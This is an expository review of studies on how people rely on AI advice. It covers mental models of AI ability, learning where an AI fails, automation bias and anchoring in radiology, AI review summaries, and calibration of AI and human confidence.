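If users believe that an AI has a single level of ability, they will think it is either better or worse than a person at every task, so it makes sense to them to use it for everything or for nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux use a theoretical model to show how this belief can persist despite a lot of experience. In the model, a firm assigns an easy task and a hard task to either people or AI, observes the results, and adjusts its opinion. When AI outperforms people on the hard task, the firm infers that AI has more ability and must therefore be better at the easy task too. The firm never settles on dividing the tasks between people and AI, even if that would earn the most.

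They tested the idea with 117 participants and two sets of mathematics problems. People had solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI had solved 66% of each. Over 60 rounds, participants gave each problem to a human or to the AI, and learned whether their choice had succeeded. They then made a final choice for ten problems of each kind. People would be expected to solve about 10 of these 20 problems, and the AI about 13. Giving the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI would produce about 14 right answers.

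About half of the participants saw an AI that had a name and displayed its answers as if it were typing. The others saw it described as a neutral "black box". In the first group, 34% handed everything to the AI and 55% found the best division of the problems, compared with 15% and 73% in the second. The difference in how many found the best division was only just statistically significant, but both differences are in the direction the theory predicts. Participants also received one-sided feedback. Those who gave the easy problems to the AI saw it succeed two times out of three, but never saw that people would have succeeded more often.

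A single accuracy figure can lead users to make the same mistake, even when the figure is true. The AI in the face-matching experiment was 93% accurate overall, and about half of the photographs showed Arab men and half showed white men. It made 11 of its 14 errors on the Arab faces, so its error rate was about 11% for Arab faces and 3% for white faces. A user who knew only the overall figure had no reason to check the Arab faces more carefully.

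But knowing this might not have been enough. Most of the participants were white, and people are generally worse at matching faces of another race, so even if they had looked harder at the Arab faces, they might have been no better than the AI. To decide when to override the AI, users need to know how its accuracy compares with their own on each kind of case, and they often misjudge their own skill as well.

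### Error boundaries that are hard to learn

Some AIs fail in ways that even an attentive user would struggle to learn. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with a game in which online workers checked objects on an assembly line for defects. A simulated AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. The worker could accept it or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. If *p* is the probability that Marvin is right, accepting is worthwhile when:

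4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 0.8

Workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed. They saw the result after every choice.

Marvin, the AI, was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and treated those as a separate problem. The worker began to act as if Marvin was unreliable on all small circles only after about 45 objects and another mistake with a red circle. Other users can generalize too far and distrust Marvin's advice on every small object, which leads them to reject good advice.

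Bansal and colleagues varied the error boundary in two ways. The first was its complexity. Workers scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on either of two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally scored lower when the objects had more features, because they had more possible rules to consider.

The second was randomness. In some versions, Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects in the bad group but was always right outside it. Workers still improved with practice, but more slowly. In another version, it failed on 85% of the bad group and 15% of everything else. The share of workers making the best choice then improved very little and stayed close to half.

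The last result probably exaggerates the difficulty somewhat, because workers had less reason to learn that boundary. When Marvin was always right outside the bad group, accepting its advice there earned 4 cents each time. When it was wrong on 15% of those objects, accepting earned an average of only 1 cent, with an occasional loss of 16, so a worker who pressed the button every time gave up very little. Each version also had only 25 workers, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. The results therefore describe the more successful players of a game in which no one had any expertise.

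Still, errors in practice can easily look random to the user. An AI may use information the user can't see, so two patients who look alike to a doctor differ in the AI's data. It may also lack information that would explain its failures, or the outcome may depend partly on chance. Bansal and colleagues suggest developers should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate AI if its error boundary is easier for users to learn.

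*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) suggests something similar, based on an experiment with a combat game. The researchers designed the AI to fail under certain conditions, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood the condition knew when to switch the AI off. Some could also keep it working by drawing the enemies out of that corner before switching it on.

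### When the AI changes

A user who has learned where an AI fails can make more mistakes after an update, even if the new version is more accurate. In the earlier 100-case example, a user who knows exactly where the AI fails gets 94 cases right: the 80 that the AI solves, and 14 of the other 20, because the user working alone is right on 70% of any group of cases.

Now an update raises the AI's accuracy from 80 to 88. The new version solves 16 of the 20 cases that the old one got wrong, but fails on 8 that it used to get right. The user doesn't know this and carries on as before:

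| | AI alone | User and AI together |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | 80 + 14 = 94 |
| After it, with the old mental model | 88 | 72 + 14 = 86 |
| After it, with an accurate mental model | 88 | 88 + 8.4 = 96.4 |

The user accepts the 8 new errors because they occur in cases where the AI used to be reliable, and ignores the AI in cases where it has improved. Together, the user and the AI now do worse than before the update, and slightly worse than someone who copied every answer from the new version.

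*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) proposes that developers keep updates compatible with what users have come to expect. Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right (72 out of 80, or 90%, in the example). They report that, in earlier experiments, more accurate but incompatible updates could lower the performance of people working with the AI. Developers can raise compatibility by penalising new errors more heavily in training, although this may reduce the update's gain in accuracy.

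Compatibility protects users from new errors but doesn't make them aware of new abilities. ChatGPT couldn't process images when Dreyfuss and Raux collected its answers in August 2023, so they left out problems that relied on pictures or charts. Later updates added that ability. Anyone who had learned to avoid giving ChatGPT such problems would have kept avoiding it until they heard about the change or tried again.

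### A task where people overrode the AI well

*An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022) found that people relied on AI much more appropriately. In the study, 132 online workers sorted distorted photographs, as in the experiments by Tejeda and colleagues, and even an AI that was less accurate than people improved the workers' results.

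The workers came close to a generous upper limit, which counted an image as right if either the person or the AI would have classified it correctly. They also did much better than the AI alone on images where they felt unsure, so they weren't simply copying it when the task became difficult.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues credit people's skill at recognising everyday objects, the feedback after every image, and having to state their confidence in each answer, which may have made them think more carefully. The experiment didn't vary any of these, so it can't show which mattered.

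The other experiments suggest that feedback isn't enough. Workers in the assembly-line game got feedback every time but still couldn't learn the most random boundary. In the experiment with easy and hard mathematics problems, 45% of those who saw the human-like AI missed the best division of work after 60 rounds of feedback.

Two other features of the image task probably helped. The AI highlighted possible categories in darker or lighter green according to its confidence, so users could see when it was unsure without learning this from experience. The AIs also tended to fail on the images that people found hard, so users could reasonably expect an AI to struggle with the same images as people. A similar expectation would be wrong for ChatGPT 3.5 and school mathematics.

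### Older systems and current language models

Much of this evidence comes from studies that didn't use language models. Marvin was a simulation, the photograph and face-matching experiments used image classifiers built for one task, and the "AI" advice in the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues came from people. These studies can show how beliefs affect reliance and what makes an error boundary hard to learn. They are less informative about a system that answers questions on almost any subject, because the user of a face-matching tool has to learn only one kind of error boundary.

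The studies of language models tested ChatGPT 3.5, Llama-2 and GPT-4, which are far behind current models. Current models rarely fail at the school mathematics in these experiments, so the older models' particular mistakes are a poor guide to what a model will get wrong today. Dreyfuss and Raux didn't present ChatGPT's results as a picture of newer models. They claim that people judge an AI by how hard tasks are for humans, even when that doesn't match what is hard for the AI, and they cite later research in which AI agents still struggled with tasks that people found simple.

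That claim is about people, so it could easily remain true after the models change. It may also become less true as people gain experience, which is why Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating their survey over time. Better models don't necessarily make the error boundary easier to learn. Users see fewer errors from a better model, and a long run of right answers can make them careless, as it did in the 2018 face-matching experiment. Language models can also word a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and users may take that fluency for certainty.

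### Teaching users where the AI fails

If wrong beliefs cause misplaced reliance, an obvious remedy is to teach users where the AI fails. How much this can help depends on how concentrated the AI's errors are. In the earlier example, the AI is right on 80 of 100 cases and the user is right on 70% of any group. Suppose 15 of the AI's 20 errors fall in one recognisable group of 20 cases. A user who learns to rely on their own judgement in that group and follow the AI everywhere else gets 14 cases right in the group and 75 outside it. The total is 89, compared with 80 for the AI alone and 70 for the user alone.

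Now suppose the errors are spread evenly, so that the same group contains only 4 of them. The user still gets 14 right there, but the AI would have got 16. Outside the group the AI is right on 64 cases, so the total is 78, compared with 80 for the AI alone. A warning about a kind of case helps only if the user is more accurate than the AI on those cases. Otherwise it leads the user to rely on the AI too little.

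In the combat game, players who understood the AI's failures used it better, which is some evidence that teaching users about those failures would help. But players who work out a hidden rule may also be more skilful or attentive than the others, so telling everyone the rule might not have the same effect. Dreyfuss and Raux propose training users to project less, but their experiment changed only how the AI appeared, which raised the share of people who found the best division from 55% to 73%. A company that gives its AI a name and a human manner may therefore make the AI's abilities harder to judge.

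Users who are given more information don't necessarily learn what it means. In another of their 2026 experiments, Kokje and colleagues showed 75 people the AI's verdict along with a percentage for how similar it rated the two faces. Most of the wrong verdicts had percentages close to the cut-off between "match" and "mismatch", so the percentage could have served as a warning. People who saw the percentage followed correct verdicts more often, but they got no better at rejecting wrong ones. The percentage might have been more useful if people had been told to check verdicts near the cut-off.

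Bansal and colleagues suggest that software could summarise an AI's known failures for its users, or keep a running record of the errors they have seen. This suits a tool whose failures can be described in a sentence, such as one that misjudges older patients with high blood pressure. But a short rule probably could not have distinguished the football problem that Llama-2 solved from the nearly identical one that it failed. For a general-purpose language model, users may have to settle for broader lessons, such as that a model that answers a hard question correctly may still get easy ones wrong. Such broad lessons could also lead users to reject more correct advice.

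## What happens when the advice comes first

Even a user who knows how accurate an AI is can misuse its advice if seeing the advice changes how they read the case. An ideal reasoner would reach the same conclusion whether they saw the advice before or after the evidence.

Suppose a radiologist has to decide whether an X-ray shows fluid in the chest, and before anyone looks, fluid is as likely as not. The odds are then 1:1. The image points away from fluid, because images like it are three times as common in patients without fluid as in patients with it. That makes the evidence 1:3. The AI reports fluid, and it is right 80% of the time whether fluid is present or absent, so its advice counts as 4:1 in favour. The ideal reasoner multiplies the odds:

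(1/1) × (1/3) × (4/1) = 4/3

Odds of 4:3 are a probability of about 57%.

Now suppose the radiologist sees the AI's report first, and the same image looks neutral, perhaps because a faint shadow now resembles fluid. The evidence from the image goes from 1:3 to 1:1, so the final odds are 4:1, or a probability of 80%. The radiologist has counted the advice twice, once as advice and once in reading the image. In total, the advice has shifted the odds by a factor of 12, which is as much as advice from an AI that is right 92% of the time should shift them.

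In this example, fluid is more likely than not either way. But if the image had favored no fluid by 8 to 1, the ideal reasoner would have put the probability of fluid at 33%, while a radiologist who saw the image as neutral would still have said 80%.

A radiologist who never looked at the image would also arrive at 80%. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, propose that overreliance often works like this. They treat it as a form of base-rate neglect, the habit of judging by a striking new piece of evidence and ignoring how likely something was beforehand. For an AI that flags a finding, the right calculation is:

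probability of the finding = (recall × prior) / (recall × prior + false positive rate × (1 − prior))

In the fluid example, recall (the share of real findings that the AI flags) is 80%, and the false positive rate (the share of healthy cases that it flags) is 20%. The prior is the probability the radiologist would give without the AI. Here it is 25%, and the formula again gives 57%. Someone who ignores the prior in effect sets it to 50% and gets 80%. The final answer therefore doesn't show whether the advice changed how the radiologist saw the image or the radiologist hardly used the image at all.

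### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to give each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
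|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

The difference between the columns is larger than the harm the wrong suggestions did, because it also includes the benefit of the right ones. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they hadn't measured how the radiologists performed without AI. If the inexperienced group would have got 60% right unaided, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

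In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out other limits of the experiment. The AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists can be misled by wrong advice, but not how often this would happen in routine screening.

Studies with other designs found smaller effects, at least among experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

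*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents on simulated breast cases. They chose the right BI-RADS category in 72.7% of cases when the AI's estimate of cancer risk was right and in 62.0% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop was larger for their decisions about what to do next, from 84.0% to 67.3% correct. One possible reason for the smaller effect on categories is that the residents saw a risk estimate and had to work out the category themselves, whereas the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues could copy the suggestion.

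Wrong advice from a person may mislead people as easily as wrong advice from an AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about as much in both cases.

### Anchoring

One explanation for these results is anchoring, in which a value or answer that people see early pulls their later judgement towards it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can have this effect on people's estimates. AI advice is usually relevant, so anchoring on it does harm only if people move further towards it than its quality justifies.

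Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured the pull of AI advice on 28 pathology experts, most of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Two weeks later they did the same with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. On average, the second estimate was roughly:

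0.55 × the expert's first estimate + 0.44 × the AI's estimate

Under time pressure, the weight on the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

Giving nearly equal weight to one's own estimate and the AI's can be sensible, and here it reduced the average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But laboratories also need to know whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells, because a common genetic test is unreliable below that level. On this question, the experts switched to the AI's answer 67 times, and more than half of those switches (38) replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

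Rosbach and colleagues divide these 38 cases by all 560 assessments and report an automation bias rate of 7%. In many of those assessments, though, the AI was right or the expert had been wrong to begin with, so the rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. Experts didn't abandon right answers more often under time pressure, but when they did, the resulting estimates were off by 28 points on average, compared with 19 without a time limit.

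The weight of 0.44 probably overstates how much the AI influenced the experts. Nobody repeated the task without AI, and people who look at an image twice often give two different estimates. Since the experts and the AI were estimating the same quantity, this kind of analysis would give the AI some weight even if the experts had never seen its estimates. Rushed estimates are also less consistent, which could explain part of the rise under time pressure. The experts always saw the advice together with the image in the second round, so the experiment can't show whether the advice would have influenced them less if it had appeared later.

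### Where people look

Advice can also change which evidence people collect. A radiologist who sees an AI's mark on one part of an image may examine that part closely and skim the rest. Researchers have measured this with eye trackers.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area, compared with 11.1% without it, and they spent 5.4 seconds on the region with the cancer, up from 4.4. They were also better at telling cancers from healthy cases. Looking at less of the image did not hurt their overall performance, because the AI usually directed them to the right place.

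Advice can do harm when the AI is wrong. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British breast-screening readers examine 60 cases without AI and then again with it six weeks later, deliberately including 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The typical reader caught 71% of these cancers without AI but only 39% with it.

The readers' eye movements changed much less than their answers. On the missed cancers, they fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without, a drop of about 6%. That seems too small to explain why they overlooked so many more cancers. They may have looked at some of these cancers and decided the areas were probably harmless because the AI hadn't marked them.

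The readers didn't go along with every mark either. The test also contained 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, and the readers cleared 39% of these with AI, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI, even though the AI had put three marks on it. Those marks had scores of only 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

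### Saved effort

People may also follow early advice because it saves them work. In the pathology experiment, the experts seemed to rely on the AI more when they had only ten seconds, which fits this explanation.

Reading times don't show such a saving. The radiologists studied by Gommers and colleagues took about 30 seconds per case with or without AI. In the study of British readers, according to AuntMinnie, the typical reading took 25 seconds when the AI made no marks and 34 seconds when it made four or more. But time is only a rough guide to effort, because a reader can spend as long as before on a case and use the time to check the AI's marks instead of searching for other problems. It remains an inference that advice saves mental effort and that people follow it for this reason.

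### No answer of one's own

A radiologist who sees the AI's report first may never find out that they would have disagreed with it, so they have no particular reason to look again.

This explanation is harder to test than the others because, when the advice comes first, nobody records the answer the user would have given without it. The explanation also assumes that people would act on a disagreement with the AI if they noticed one. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six radiologists followed wrong advice in about a third of cases, whether it came before or after their own reading, but larger trials of the two orders have had conflicting results.

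### When the AI gets too little weight

People who see advice together with the problem can also give it too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Five specialists set the correct answers.

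The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they shifted their assessments towards them, but their accuracy didn't improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI gave an abnormality a probability close to zero, but reduced it when the AI gave an intermediate probability or when the radiologist, working alone, had been confident that nothing was wrong.

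Extra information can't make an ideal reasoner worse on average, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake with a model of how people combine the two sources:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(odds from the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

If the AI and the radiologist draw on separate information, an ideal reasoner has *b* and *d* equal to 1. The radiologists' *b* was 0.26 and their *d* was 0.87, so they gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own reading. In the fluid example, a radiologist with these weights would treat the AI's 4:1 as about 1.4:1 and the image's 1:3 as about 1:2.6. They would put the probability of fluid at 36% instead of 57% and wrongly override the AI.

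The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This second mistake is why the AI's predictions sometimes did harm. Giving the predictions too little weight can't explain the harm by itself, because someone who makes only that mistake still moves in the right direction, just not far enough.

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and estimates a 60% probability that the patient has it, while the AI estimates 30% from the same shadow. The radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, so the new information is that an accurate system gave a lower estimate, and they should probably go below 60%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence will instead go above 60%, because 30% is higher than the 10% base rate.

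The radiologists' answers fitted this pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, while an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. The researchers calculated that treating the two sources as independent would move people's estimates in the wrong direction in about a fifth of all assessments. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction did make the radiologists less accurate.

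This is also double counting, but it doesn't depend on seeing the advice first. A radiologist who studies the X-ray, writes down 60% and then sees the AI's 30% can still count the shadow twice.

These results and those of Dratsch and colleagues, whose radiologists seemed to follow the AI far too readily, can both be true, because people who underuse good advice overall can still follow wrong advice in many individual cases. The radiologists in Dratsch's study also saw a single suggested category, from a system that had just been right ten times in a row. Participants in the other study saw a list of probabilities, after studying fifty examples of the AI's output and reading about its accuracy. The form of the advice and what people had already learned about the AI could each affect how much weight they gave it, but neither study tested this.

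### AI summaries and chat assistants

Outside medicine, many people now see AI advice at the top of a web page. Amazon shows an AI summary of customer reviews before the reviews, and Google puts an AI overview above its search results. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this placement matters.

The researchers showed 278 people four products from Amazon: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first read the seller's description and rated how they felt about the product on a five-point scale. Half then saw the AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. Everyone rated the product again after each step. The researchers had written a positive and a negative version of each summary by reversing its judgements, such as changing "easy to set up" to "hard to set up", so the summary sometimes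 contradicted the reviews.

A summary moved ratings in its own direction by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews, but only by about 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. The researchers estimated that a negative summary shown first lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by only about 0.3, perhaps partly because the seller's description had left less room for ratings to rise.

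Wang and colleagues interpret the effect of order as anchoring. But even an ideal reasoner would learn less from a summary after reading some of the reviews it is supposed to summarise. The experiment also measured how much each source changed people's ratings, which doesn't show that their final opinions depended on the order. When the reviews contradicted a summary people had already seen, their ratings moved a long way back towards the reviews.

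In real life, many people may never read the reviews. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw an AI summary in their search results were less likely to click on the links below it. In the experiment, everyone saw both the summary and the reviews. Participants also rated each product before they saw the summary, which shoppers normally don't do, and they imagined they were buying for a friend. Real summaries are usually more balanced than the ones in the experiment.

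Participants often failed to notice what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their rating more, while the opposite happened in only about 5% of cases. People who already believe they are discounting the AI have little reason to heed a warning to be more sceptical.

Chat assistants use the one-stage flow for almost any question. A user who asks whether a contract clause is enforceable, or why a program crashes, usually gets a complete answer straight away. Some users will have thought about the problem first, but the software normally doesn't ask what they concluded, so anyone who wants a second opinion has to form their own before asking. Unlike a red triangle on an X-ray, the reply also tends to include an argument, so users who haven't thought about the problem read the AI's reasons before working out their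 own.

### A wrong belief and no first answer

A user with a poor mental model and no first answer has little to check the advice against. To see how the two problems combine in the fluid example, suppose the AI is still right 80% of the time, but some users believe it is right 95% of the time and therefore count its advice as 19:1 evidence instead of 4:1. The table gives the probability of fluid each user would reach.

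| | Knows the AI is 80% accurate | Believes it is 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the image independently (1:3) | 57% | 86% |
| Finds the image neutral after seeing the advice (1:1) | 80% | 95% |

Seeing the image as neutral triples the odds of fluid, and the wrong belief about the AI raises them almost fivefold. These errors multiply, turning odds of 4:3 into 19:1. Fixing only one still leaves the user far too sure. A wrong belief can also work in the other direction, since a user who thinks the AI is useless and has formed no opinion of the image has no good reason to accept or reject the advice.

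Both problems were present in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The AI's first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to think it was very reliable, and the radiologists didn't record their own answers before seeing its later suggestions. We can't tell from the results how much each problem contributed.

General knowledge about AI may not be enough to protect people from bad advice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those given language model advice that contained serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given the model's normal advice. The course didn't prevent this harm, but it may have reduced it, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

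Wrong beliefs about the AI could also explain why radiologists gave little weight to its predictions on chest X-rays. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists combined the information badly or combined it correctly but misunderstood how the AI works.

None of these experiments varied both what users knew about the AI's failures and whether they answered before seeing its advice. An experiment could do so by explaining the AI's error boundary to half of the participants and having half of each group answer first. Explaining the boundary and having people answer first may each help only when combined with the other, so a study that changed just one could find no benefit.

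## Matching confidence to accuracy, in the AI and in the user

An AI that reports how likely it is to be right on each case could save its users from having to learn where it fails. A radiologist who sees "95%" beside one finding and "55%" beside another doesn't need to know which kinds of image the tool tends to get wrong. But the figures help only if they are accurate and the radiologist also has an accurate idea of their own chances of being right.

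### Measuring calibration

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, define perfect calibration for an AI that estimates the probability that the answer to a question is yes. For every value *b*:

P(the answer is yes | the AI's estimate is *b*) = *b*

The AI's confidence matches its accuracy if, out of a hundred cases where it gives a 70% chance of yes, the answer is yes in about 70. The same definition applies to people's confidence in their own answers.

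Real confidence ratings are never perfectly calibrated, so researchers measure how far off they are. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sort answers into bins by confidence (50–60%, 60–70% and so on), find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

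The Brier score doesn't need bins. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared distance between confidence and result:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

Lower is better on both measures. Someone who gives 50% to everything has a Brier score of 0.25.

The user in the earlier 100-case example is right on 70 cases. Here are three ways that user could feel about their answers:

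| Confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every case | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% on every case | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 50 cases (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 |

A user who says 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence gives no clue to which answers are wrong. If their confidence varies as in the last row, they know that most of their mistakes are among the 50 unsure answers. Expected calibration error misses this difference, but the Brier score captures it, because it combines three quantities:

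Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right, and here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Reliability is the calibration error, which adds 0.04 for the overconfident user. Resolution measures how much the share of right answers differs between confidence levels, and it subtracts 0.04 for the user whose confidence varies.

The AUC, or area under the curve, also measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, usually with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The user with varying confidence has an AUC of about 0.74.

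### Comparing two confidences

Suppose a user and an AI disagree. The user feels 90% sure and the AI reports 80% confidence, so the user overrules it. But people who feel this sure may be right only 70% of the time, while the AI is right 80% of the time. If the user goes with their own answer in each of 100 cases, they get 70 right, ten fewer than if they had copied the AI.

The next table shows how many answers would be right if the user always chose between their own answer and the AI's by taking the more confident one. The AI is right 80% of the time throughout, and its errors are independent of the user's. In the last column, the AI overstates its confidence, reporting 95% for every answer.

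| User's confidence | AI gives 80% | AI gives 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every case | 70 | 80 |
| 70% on every case | 80 | 80 |
| 90% on half the cases, 50% on the rest | 85 | 80 |

A user with an AI does better than the AI alone only when the AI's confidence and the user's are both accurate, and the user's varies from case to case. A user who learns that they are right 70% of the time on average will defer to the AI on everything, and so do no better than the AI alone. An AI that overstates its confidence improves an overconfident user's results, because the two errors cancel out.

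Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are You Really Sure?* that researchers had mostly worked on improving or displaying the AI's confidence and had neglected the user's, assuming that people could judge their own.

### Showing the AI's confidence

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran an early test of confidence displays. They asked 72 online workers to predict from census details whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers made a prediction, then chose between it and the AI's. Some also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people, and these figures were well calibrated.

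Workers who didn't see the AI's confidence switched to its answer about equally often whether that confidence was high or low. Workers who saw it switched more often when it was above 80%, as they should have, but their final predictions were no more accurate than those of workers who didn't see it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest this happened because the workers and the AI found the same people hard to judge. The workers were less accurate than the AI at every level of AI confidence. When the AI was unsure, they had good reason to doubt it but no better answer. When it was sure, they usually agreed with it already. The experiment had only nine people in each of its eight versions, so it could also have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

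Ma and colleagues later gave the same kind of task to 94 people, again with well-calibrated confidence figures. People who saw the figures accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. The figures seem to have worked like a general warning that the AI could be wrong.

How useful a display is also depends on the AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave students either visual puzzles or reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. The AI got six of every ten right. Some students saw only its answer, and others also saw an explanation or the probability it gave each option.

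On the puzzles, students who saw the probabilities got 60.5% right, the highest of the groups with AI help, but the differences between those groups could be due to chance. The researchers then tested a simple rule on the same students' answers, using the AI's answer when its top probability was far enough ahead of the next one and the student's answer otherwise. This would have got 69.5% right, so the probabilities seem to have contained useful information that the students didn't fully use.

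On the law school questions, students who saw probabilities got 47.0% right, about the same as the 48.5% of students who saw only the AI's answer. The AI, ChatGPT-5, often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so students couldn't use the probabilities to spot its mistakes. Students who read its explanations instead got 72.5% right. Each group had 20 students and the two tasks used different AIs, so the experiments can't show exactly why results differed so much between displays.

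### Confidence in words

Chat assistants don't usually give a percentage for how confident they are in an answer, so users have to judge from the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in such answers with the models' own. They calculated a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned internally, for instance to each option in a multiple-choice question. Participants weren't shown the model's confidence. They saw the question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

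On the multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. They were also much worse than the models' internal figures at separating right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People may have overestimated the models' accuracy partly because they were used to models being right more often.

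In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied the length. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and the stated level of certainty. People were much more confident in answers when the wording expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when explanations were longer, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest version).

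The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the responses in which the two matched. In those responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate.

The reason was probably the same as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and across the multiple-choice experiments they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Outside an experiment, a user who learns that an answer is doubtful can look it up or ask someone, so honest wording may help more there than it did here.

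These models are old, but *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) suggests that part of the problem remains. It reviews studies from 2024 and 2025 that used language models' confidence to separate right answers to factual questions from wrong ones, mostly with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85. The paper argues that a model can estimate its average error rate well without being able to identify which answers are wrong.

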